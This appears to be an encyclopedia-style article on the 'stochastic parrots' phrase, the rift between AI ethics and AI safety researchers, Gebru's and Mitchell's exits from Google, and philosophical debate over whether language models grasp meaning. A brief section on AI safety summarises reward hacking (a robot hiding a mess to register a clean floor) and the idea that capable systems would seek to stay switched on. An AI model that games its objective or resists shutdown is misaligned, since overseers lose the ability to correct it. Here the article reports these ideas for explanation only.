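# Stochastic parrots and the split between AI safety and AI ethics

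## The two research communities and how the dispute began

The term "stochastic parrot" describes a large language model as a system that stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, introduced the phrase at an academic conference in March 2021. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru is a computer scientist who had co-led an AI ethics team at Google until a few months earlier. The phrase soon became a slogan in a wider dispute between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, misinformation or the exploitation of workers. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI acting as humans intend and how to prevent anyone from using it to cause a catastrophe.

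Three claims recur in the dispute. One is that language models only recombine text, so their fluent answers reflect which words occurred together in the training data and nothing about what the words mean. If this is right, readers supply the meaning themselves, and they are mistaken if they think the model understands.

The distraction argument is that focusing on catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. Some proponents add that AI companies encourage this diversion because it suits them.

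People who describe the field as divided claim that the two communities have separate members, methods and institutions and seldom work together. They also claim that laws and public bodies take up one set of concerns and neglect the other.

### What a language model is

A language model is a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. The simplest kind counts how often each word follows a given sequence of words. *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 explainer by Sánchez García and Gasser that is sympathetic to Gebru, uses the English Bible as the training text. Seventy-five different words follow "In the" in the Bible, most often "day". To generate text, the program in effect rolls a seventy-five-sided die, weighted by how often each word occurred in that position. If the die lands on "beginning", the program looks up what follows "In the beginning" and rolls again.

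In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "day" a probability of 0.30 after "In the", gives "beginning" 0.10, and divides the other 0.60 among the remaining seventy-three words. After "In the beginning", it gives "God" a probability of 0.50. The probability that it continues "In the" with "beginning God" is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.

Modern models replace the counting with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. During training, a program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.10 gives a penalty of 2.30, and a probability of 0.50 gives only 0.69. The training algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower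 the penalty. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent a year at the AI company OpenAI, describes its model GPT-3 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* as the product of trillions of rounds of this process. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, and its training text was a large fraction of the open internet. The most complex counting models look back about eight words, by Sánchez García and Gasser's figures, while the networks of 2021 could use more than two thousand. Nearly every context of that length is new, so a network cannot simply look up what followed it before, and the dispute is about what it does instead.

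A system that only continues text is awkward to use because it may follow a question with another question, so developers train it further. In the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, people first write example answers for the model to imitate. They then compare the model's own answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, people are predicted to pick it about 73 percent of the time. Finally, the language model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model.

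Developers can leave out the human judges when a program can check the answer. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, writes code, or drafts a formal proof. A checker compares the result with the known solution, runs the code against tests, or verifies the proof line by line, and the algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The model still produces text piece by piece from probabilities, but those probabilities now depend on which answers people preferred and which attempts worked, as well as on what people wrote. Neither method was in general use when Bender and colleagues wrote about BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

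### AI ethics

AI ethics took shape in the mid-2010s around decisions that institutions were handing over to software, such as who gets a loan or who awaits trial in jail. Errors in these decisions can change a life. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) traces the field to an annual workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which first met in 2014. Moritz Hardt, who co-founded the workshop, recalls that most colleagues thought the topic silly because they believed humans were biased and algorithms were not. By 2016 the meeting filled a hall at New York University's law school, and the audience included staff of the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission.

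Much of the early work on fairness was mathematical. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. This would violate one definition of fairness, which requires that among people who do not go on to reoffend, the program flags the same share of each group as dangerous. The company that made COMPAS disputed the analysis, and researchers continued to argue about which definition courts should use.

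The best-known audit is "Gender Shades", which Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Gebru published in February 2018. They tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, including IBM's and Microsoft's, and compared error rates between groups. The services were nearly perfect on white men, but the error rate for dark-skinned women was up to 35 percent, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. The likely cause was that photographs scraped from the web over-represent men and white and Western people. IBM and Microsoft, where Gebru worked at the time, both issued contrite statements. Gebru next worked on documentation. "Datasheets for Datasets" asked engineers to record what their training data contains, and "Model Cards", written with Margaret Mitchell and others at Google, covered the conditions under which a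 system works well or badly.

The workshop led to a conference, now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), where the parrot paper later appeared. The conference's sponsors in 2019 included Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter. The field's dependence on the industry it studied was unusual. In chemicals or mining, as Simonite notes, independent experts distrust pollution research paid for by the polluter, but company employees were central to the study of AI's harms.

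The field also broadened beyond formulas. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers typically ask whose values a system's objective represents, which groups its mistakes harm, and who is legally responsible for those mistakes. They tend to seek remedies in regulation, institutional oversight and giving affected people a say in the design.

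### AI safety

AI safety began with philosophical arguments about hypothetical machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer whose essays gathered a following from the mid-2000s, holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the outcome of building a superintelligence could be extremely good or extremely bad, so work on the problem has to come before the machine is built.

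Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the reasoning in two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant system might care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that nearly every final goal makes certain intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Together they imply that a very capable system with carelessly chosen goals would come into conflict with people even without malice. Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, concedes that the framework is not a theorem and claims only that it has withstood more than a decade of scrutiny.

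The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned these worries into an engineering agenda. Several of its authors worked at Google Brain, the laboratory that later housed Gebru's team. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

- negative side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because nothing in its objective mentions vases
- reward hacking, as when it hides a mess so as to register a clean floor
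- scalable oversight, since people cannot inspect every action it takes
- safe exploration, since it should not find out by experiment what a wet mop does to a power socket
- robustness to distributional shift, since habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory

This agenda led to research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), on controlling systems that may not be trustworthy, and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Aaronson had known of the movement since about 2006 but kept his distance because he thought its members had neither experiments nor a rigorous mathematical theory to show them when they were wrong. He changed his mind because systems such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to test.

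Much of the field's early money and recruitment came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Parts of the movement treat the survival of future generations as a moral priority. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, was a major funder. The FTX Future Fund also backed the field, but it shut down in November 2022 when its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune in a financial scandal. This left some projects without money they had counted on. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also employ safety researchers.

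The line between the two communities is blurred. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the usual portraits of them as stereotypes. They also object to the labels, because keeping the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it misidentifies, and calling discrimination a "near-term" problem suggests that it will soon go away. But they think the communities differ deeply on whether uncontrollable autonomous systems will become possible. People in AI safety generally expect that they will, while people in AI ethics generally rate the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of the quarrels about priorities, money and good faith follow from this difference.

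### The quarrel before the parrot paper

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made the distraction argument in print more than four years before the stochastic parrots paper appeared. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a comment published in *Nature* in October 2016, they argued that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They had helped to organise workshops on AI for the White House that year, and were struck to learn that hospitals and courts were using such systems although there was no agreed method for measuring the lasting effects on the people concerned.

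Crawford and Calo sorted the existing responses into three types. Companies complied with rules and dealt with scandals after they happened. Designers tried to build users' values into products, usually assuming that the product would be built. Commentators ran thought experiments about a machine that destroys humanity or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo considered all three valuable but insufficient. They proposed social-systems analysis, which follows a system's effects through the institution that uses it. Their clearest example is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. Explaining the error required knowing the hospital's rule that such patients went straight to intensive care, which meant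 they rarely appeared in the training records as people who later needed further care.

The example makes a good case for studying deployed systems, but it gives less support to the claim that apocalyptic scenarios were a distraction, because Crawford and Calo gave no estimate of how much research or money those scenarios were absorbing. They only asserted that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate. Gebru drew a similar contrast at about the same time. After a 2016 conference at which she counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees, she wrote on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers.

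By November 2022 the tone had worsened. Aaronson told students in Texas that when he entered the field, he had to learn that AI ethics and AI alignment (his term for the safety side) were "two communities that despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. He added that the ethics people were almost all on the political left, while the alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. Häggström quotes the remark and finds it too pointed, though truer than he would like. Aaronson was a newcomer making a joke, so judging how separate the two groups are requires publication data.

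### The departures from Google

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images in words. In September 2020, when Google was already using the language model BERT in its search engine, Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of language models like it. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's graduate students. The paper reviewed earlier studies and reported no new experiments, and Mitchell thought it would probably bore people.

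In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google team's names off it. Gebru's manager had a document listing the objections, with instructions to read it to her but not give her a copy. On 1 December Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for later work. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to settle her team. The same day she emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and advising colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. The following night Kacholia rejected the offer, criticised the message to the list, and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects".

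Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full alongside Gebru's. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru demanded to know the identity of everyone consulted and said she would leave if Google refused, and Google accepted "her decision to resign".

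Gebru says she never resigned. In NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure* (2020), she said the company had "resignated" her, a word she took from her colleagues. She guessed that managers had been looking for a reason to dismiss her, largely because she spoke up and because of the kind of papers she wanted to write. In her email to the list, she also disputed the claim that the review was rushed. She wrote that more than thirty researchers had received the draft, and that the public relations and policy staff had known of the project before she began writing.

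The two sides agree that Gebru made a conditional offer to leave, but disagree about whether that amounts to resigning. Google's version is weaker, because Kacholia set an earlier departure date and cited Gebru's message to the list as well as her conditions. Dean's complaint about the paper's scholarship is stronger as a criticism than as a reason to block it. Authors normally respond to complaints about missing citations by adding them, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter condemning the affair as research censorship and retaliation.

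Gebru's departure led to Mitchell's. Mitchell was convinced that Gebru had been removed because of sexism and racism, and she ran an automated search of her corporate email. Simonite's sources said she was looking for her own notes on discriminatory incidents, while Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, writes that she was looking for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Google's statement, quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), cited several breaches of its conduct and security rules, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. Also on 19 February, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry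 into Gebru's exit. It kept the findings private and announced that executives' pay would depend partly on diversity goals.

Google's objections concerned energy use and bias, while Gebru and Mitchell complained of censorship and discrimination. Extinction risk was not at issue, and AI safety researchers had no part in the conflict, but it contributed indirectly to the wider dispute. Bristow and colleagues list among the ethics side's grievances that companies have penalised people for raising present harms, and that many of the same companies now invest heavily in the safety side's concerns, or at least profess to share them. The affair also made the paper famous before it was published. Newspapers had been writing about it for three months when it appeared in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, outside the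 industry.

The argument continued in late 2026. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) called it untenable to acknowledge the technology's harms and still make room for responsible use. Technology executives spent weeks warning of catastrophic or existential risk, then signed a voluntary safety standard at the White House. Days later, the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney (2026) published an interview with Gebru. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson jokingly credited stochastic parrots with the proof in the headline of his blog post that day.

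| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets out a technical research agenda |
| October 2016 | Crawford and Calo publish the distraction argument in *Nature* |
| February 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru publish "Gender Shades" |
| December 2020 | Gebru leaves Google |
| February 2021 | Google fires Mitchell |
| March 2021 | The parrot paper appears at the FAccT conference |
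| November 2022 | Aaronson describes the two communities' hostility; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2026 | Technology executives sign a voluntary safety standard at the White House |
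| November 2026 | Anthropic's models prove the Riemann hypothesis |

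## The argument that language models combine words without meaning

The best-known sentence of the parrot paper rests on an argument that Bender had published eight months earlier with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) objected to how researchers and journalists described models such as BERT. On its blog, Google credited BERT with understanding the intent behind a search, and academic papers wrote of "machine comprehension". Bender and Koller considered such descriptions gross overclaims if meant literally, and they tried to show that no model, whatever its size, could understand language if it was trained only to predict text.

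### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller start by defining form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, which lies outside language and is what a speaker or writer wants to get across. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and a pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use e to evoke i. Understanding, in their definition, is the process of getting from e to i.

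A guest who remarks "It's cold in here", for example, may want to report the temperature or may want the host to close the window. M contains a pair for each intent, and the host chooses between them by noticing the open window and guessing what the guest wants. Bender and Koller add an intermediate step, in which the listener works out the conventional meaning s that an expression keeps on every occasion. English has a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, between expressions and conventional meanings. The listener reconstructs s first and then infers i, and this inference can take some effort. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

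The other premise is that training text contains only form. A model that learns by predicting text receives the expression in each pair but never the intent or meaning paired with it. Bender and Koller conclude that the model can learn neither M nor C, and that more text will not help because it only adds more expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with Java, a programming language, because a program's meaning can be defined exactly as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub but on no examples of programs running, and a tester then asks it to execute one. They admit that the test is ridiculous. Their point is that it is unfair because the training data left out what programs do.

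Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They counted the tests as partial grounding, a partial connection to something outside the text. This concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge, because ordinary prose also records what happened after somebody spoke, such as a reply, a misunderstanding or a cake that failed to rise. A definition of meaning cannot establish whether a learner needs special equipment to learn from such records, because that depends on how learning algorithms work.

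Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from television or radio. These findings are good evidence that infants need interaction, but weaker evidence about a system that learns by a different method from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

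### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

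O has no trouble with small talk. But one day A sends B instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went. O has never seen a coconut or a rope. It has noticed that these words turn up in similar places to "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with praise, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

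The story resembles two older arguments. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect and still denied that there was any understanding. Bender and Koller also deny understanding, but they predict that the answers will go wrong.

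The octopus example therefore has to support a claim about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning. O's words might mean nothing to O even if A never found out. The claim about behaviour is that O's messages will eventually differ from those of someone who knows what coconuts and bears are. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. A pocket calculator has no communicative intents and no list of sums, but it correctly answers sums that nobody has typed before. O also had only two people's messages to learn from, while the training text of a large model describes ropes, catapults and bears at length. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of form is irrelevant. That holds for their claim about meaning, but the quantity does affect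 what a system can do.

Some translation systems had begun to learn from separate texts in two languages, without any paired translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever matched those trained on pairs, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then concluded that accurate translation might not require understanding. Once they accept that, success at a task no longer counts as evidence of understanding, and their claim about meaning no longer implies that a model will fail at any task.

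### What the 2021 paper argued

Only part of the parrot paper concerns meaning. Bender and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big, and they began with energy and money. Earlier researchers had estimated that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The estimate was that high because it included an automated search for the best design. A single training run of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper's main complaint was that the people harmed by climate change were not the ones benefiting from the models. People in the Maldives may lose their islands by 2100, and floods had just hit 800,000 people in Sudan, yet nobody was building comparable models in their languages, Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic.

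Bender and colleagues next argue that a large training dataset is not necessarily a diverse one. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of the site's American users were men, and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering narrowed the range of voices further. The makers of one large dataset, which Google used for a model with over a trillion parameters, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 forbidden words. Most of the words were sexual, so the filter also weakened the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. A model trained once on such data may also preserve older attitudes after a social movement has changed how people talk. Bender and colleagues warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset grows too large to document after the fact. They advised developers to collect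 only as much text as they could afford to document.

They then argued that research effort was being misdirected. About 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much of this work aimed to raise scores on tests of language understanding. Drawing on Bender and Koller, they doubted that higher scores brought the field closer to machines that understand language, because models could succeed by exploiting accidental cues in the tests.

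In its discussion of fluent text, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that people interpret language by picturing whoever produced it, including that person's beliefs and aims, even when there is no such person. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (pp. 616–617).

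"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that extremists could fill a recruitment forum with imaginary sympathisers, that biased output could enter the training data of later models, and that attackers could extract personal information a model had memorised. Fluent errors in machine translation had already misled people. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook greeting, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues recommended that teams imagine how a project might fail before they start it, and that researchers consider watermarks to make synthetic text detectable.

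Most of the criticisms in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" would stand even if language models understood every word. Energy use and undocumented data do not depend on a theory of meaning, and a biased system would be no less biased if it understood the slurs it produced. The Palestinian man meant something by his words, and the translation software garbled it. The paper depends on Bender and Koller's argument mainly for its complaint about research and its explanation of why readers find synthetic text coherent. Harm of the kind the paper predicted would therefore not prove that its definition of a stochastic parrot is right.

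### Where the phrase came from

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known AI safety researchers, also compared language models to parrots. He wrote of "randomized parrots" in an email in September 2020, the month in which Gebru and Bender decided to write their paper. He agreed with the ethics researchers that the language models of the time did not understand their output. People who hold that view can still fear what later systems will do.

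*Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) contains a conversation from October 2024 in which Bender explained the metaphor. She meant it to show vividly that language models handle only the form of language. She now regrets the noun, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives, and prefers to start from the verb "to parrot", which means to repeat without understanding. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the repetition is not word for word. The objection that models write sentences nobody has written before therefore does not refute the metaphor.

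Bender also recalled that she and her co-authors felt they were taking a risk. In late 2020, most language models ranked candidate sentences in transcription and translation systems, where a human speaker or writer supplied the content, and did not write text for readers. Chatbots soon made synthetic text commonplace, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", which Bender read as belittling people to make bigger claims for his product.

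In the same conversation, Bender said the phrase means a model has no inner life. The 2021 definition does not mention inner life. This is a further claim that needs its own argument, because a system could lack all experience and still keep track of what words stand for.

### Three readings

The phrase has taken on other meanings too. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists at least seven claims that people make with it, and complains that critics who lose the argument on one version can switch to another without saying so. Distinguishing three readings is enough to clarify most of the dispute.

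Some people call language models stochastic parrots because of how they define understanding and meaning. In their view, to understand is to recover a speaker's intent, and meaning ties words to something outside language. By these definitions, a system trained only on text does not understand, however well it performs.

Others mean something that experiments can test. Their claim, the strong parrot hypothesis, is that surface patterns, such as which words occur together, are enough to explain what language models do. If so, models should fail when testers remove accidental cues, and researchers should find no structures inside the network that track the things a text is about. Bender and colleagues' 2021 wording invites this reading. They deny that generated text is grounded in communicative intent or "any model of the world", and the second denial sounds like a claim about what the network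 contains. They also write that no actual language understanding takes place, citing experiments in which altered test data exposed spurious cues.

The LessWrong post goes further and says the definition describes a Markov chain, in effect the simple counting model. That is unfair, because Bender and colleagues contrast counting models with newer networks that use far more context. But "haphazardly" suggests something cruder than a network with billions of adjusted parameters, and it is understandable that readers take the word literally.

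The phrase can also serve as a warning about how people respond to chatbots. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) recalls ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It swapped pronouns and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum cast the program as a psychotherapist, a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world, yet users formed attachments to it.

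Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer sympathetic to the 2021 paper, reads the definition similarly, as describing fluent text that has no informed intention behind it and for which nobody is accountable. But he objects to the statement that generated text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because an entire industry now calibrates models to an imagined reader. Training with human feedback, which developers adopted after the paper appeared, does this almost literally.

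### Philosophical replies

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have attacked both of Bender and Koller's premises. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject the idea that training text is only form. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand while a student named Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

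Now suppose Luke had never heard of Peano before reading one sentence that contained the same mistake. He still refers to Peano, although his only substantive belief about the man is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with externalism, a view they take from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. A chain of uses connects Luke's word, through a community of speakers, to Peano himself. In the same way, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". A language model's training text consists of words with such histories, so the words the model produces may refer too, even if it has no access to those histories.

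Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. It depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and perhaps on whether it can intend, in some minimal sense, to use words as the community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that a model cannot have such an intention. They point out that Kripke himself required one, since someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. In their own example, Sita sees something in a window, believes it is a flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else thinks she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention helped determine what "bat" meant.

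The example gives good reason to think that intentions matter for human speakers, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that models lack them is weaker. They write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true where the word enters the network, but the network then adjusts the vector to fit the whole sequence, as Borchmann (2025) explains in *Language Models Model Language*. "Bat" ends up with different numbers after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. That difference may not amount to an intention, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain why it doesn't.

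Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they do not refute Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They acknowledge in a footnote that they ask whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words refer to. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts because A and B used the word that way, but the octopus would still not recognise a coconut.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the definition instead, arguing that a word's meaning lies mostly in its conceptual role, that is, in how the concept relates to other concepts. A country could make its postage stamps from clear glass or make them bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People can recognise all of these as stamps without having considered such cases when they learned the word, because they know how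 stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains evidence of such relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements contain evidence of gravity. On this account, O knows part of what "coconut" means, but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. People who used the word "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition were in a similar position.

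Piantadosi and Hill accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that reference is the key to meaning, and list meaningful terms that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine". This objection fails because Bender and Koller defined meaning through communicative intents, which they said can concern a purely hypothetical world. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Bender and Koller grant that BERT probably learned an incomplete but potentially useful reflection of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill would call that reflection a part of meaning, and they add that experience of acting and perceiving may lead to the richest understanding.

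Theories that explain meaning by conceptual role have their own problem, which Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates. It describes a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, "water" plays the same role in both languages but refers to different liquids, so role alone does not determine what a word refers to. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the related objection that even a theory that explains meaning through inference has to link "this is a cat" to the experience of seeing a cat.

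Borchmann, a researcher at the software company Snowflake, takes the most radical position. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as the totality of all that people say and write. By that definition, a model of texts is a model of language, and it is a mistake to demand something behind the texts. But Mańczak admitted that definitions are circular unless people take the meanings of some words as given, and Harnad's dictionary reader needs outside help with those same words. Borchmann also calls it irrelevant whether a model's correct use of a word such as "justice" amounts to human-like understanding. Bender and Koller were asking that question, so his argument does not answer them.

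According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers should try to resolve the debate by examining a model's internal representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding would provide. The survey also cites a 2022 poll of language technology researchers, about half of whom thought that text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language.

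### The clarifications of 2026

Bender and Mitchell both returned to the phrase in 2026. In her essay, Bender says it describes language models and is not an empirical hypothesis, which fits the definitional reading. She also accepts that models trained on both images and text have a thin kind of understanding. This is consistent with her 2020 view, shared with Koller, that photographs or records of interaction could supply some of what text lacks.

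Her disclaimer is harder to reconcile with the encyclopedia article, where Bender offers what she calls "an alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason. On this hypothesis, the system repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it mistake the result for reasoning. That is a claim about what explains the test results, and further tests can count against it.

Mitchell narrows the scope in another way, by distinguishing language models from AI systems. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she says that the systems are not stochastic parrots, but she still uses the phrase to guard against assuming that human-like output comes from a human-like mechanism. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio similarly retreats from describing agentic systems as parrots. Because these systems act through several models and tools, he calls them "stochastic flocks" instead.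 He still doubts that tools change much at the level of meaning, because a program that looks up whether a train has left receives the answer as more text.

Changes in training matter more to the original argument than tools do. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase "stochastic parrots" described models trained only to predict text, and that today's models are nothing like them. Bender and Koller had already limited their argument to such models by defining a language model as a system trained only on string prediction. Training against automatic checks provides the link between a program and its results that was missing from the Java example, so the premise that the model has seen only form no longer holds for code and formal mathematics. The argument keeps some of its force for coconuts and bears, where a model still depends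 on photographs, human ratings and other people's descriptions.

As a definition, then, "stochastic parrot" still rules out understanding in a model trained only on text, but it doesn't rule out any achievement. People who accept the definition can also accept that a model has found a new mathematical proof, and they cannot infer from the word "parrot" that a model will fail at a task or that it is harmless. Anyone who uses the phrase to dismiss warnings about dangerous capabilities must rely on the strong parrot hypothesis, which rules out far more and is therefore easier to refute.

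The warning is against inferring from fluent text that a person vouches for it. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggested testing this by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. Making the model more capable does not change the answer, but a company could change it by accepting liability for its model's statements.

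## Experiments on whether language models only recombine text

The strong parrot hypothesis predicts that a network trained only on symbols will contain no usable record of what they describe. It also predicts that a model will do worse when a tester alters a familiar task, and will fail when the correct answer is unlike anything in its training text. Bender has replied that her phrase is a description, not a hypothesis, but anyone who uses it to say what models cannot do is making predictions like these.

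The predictions are meaningful only if "surface" is defined narrowly. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly everything a model does counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be arbitrarily abstract. They take the hypothesis to cover concrete regularities, such as which symbols follow one another and which tend to appear close together.

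### Looking inside the network

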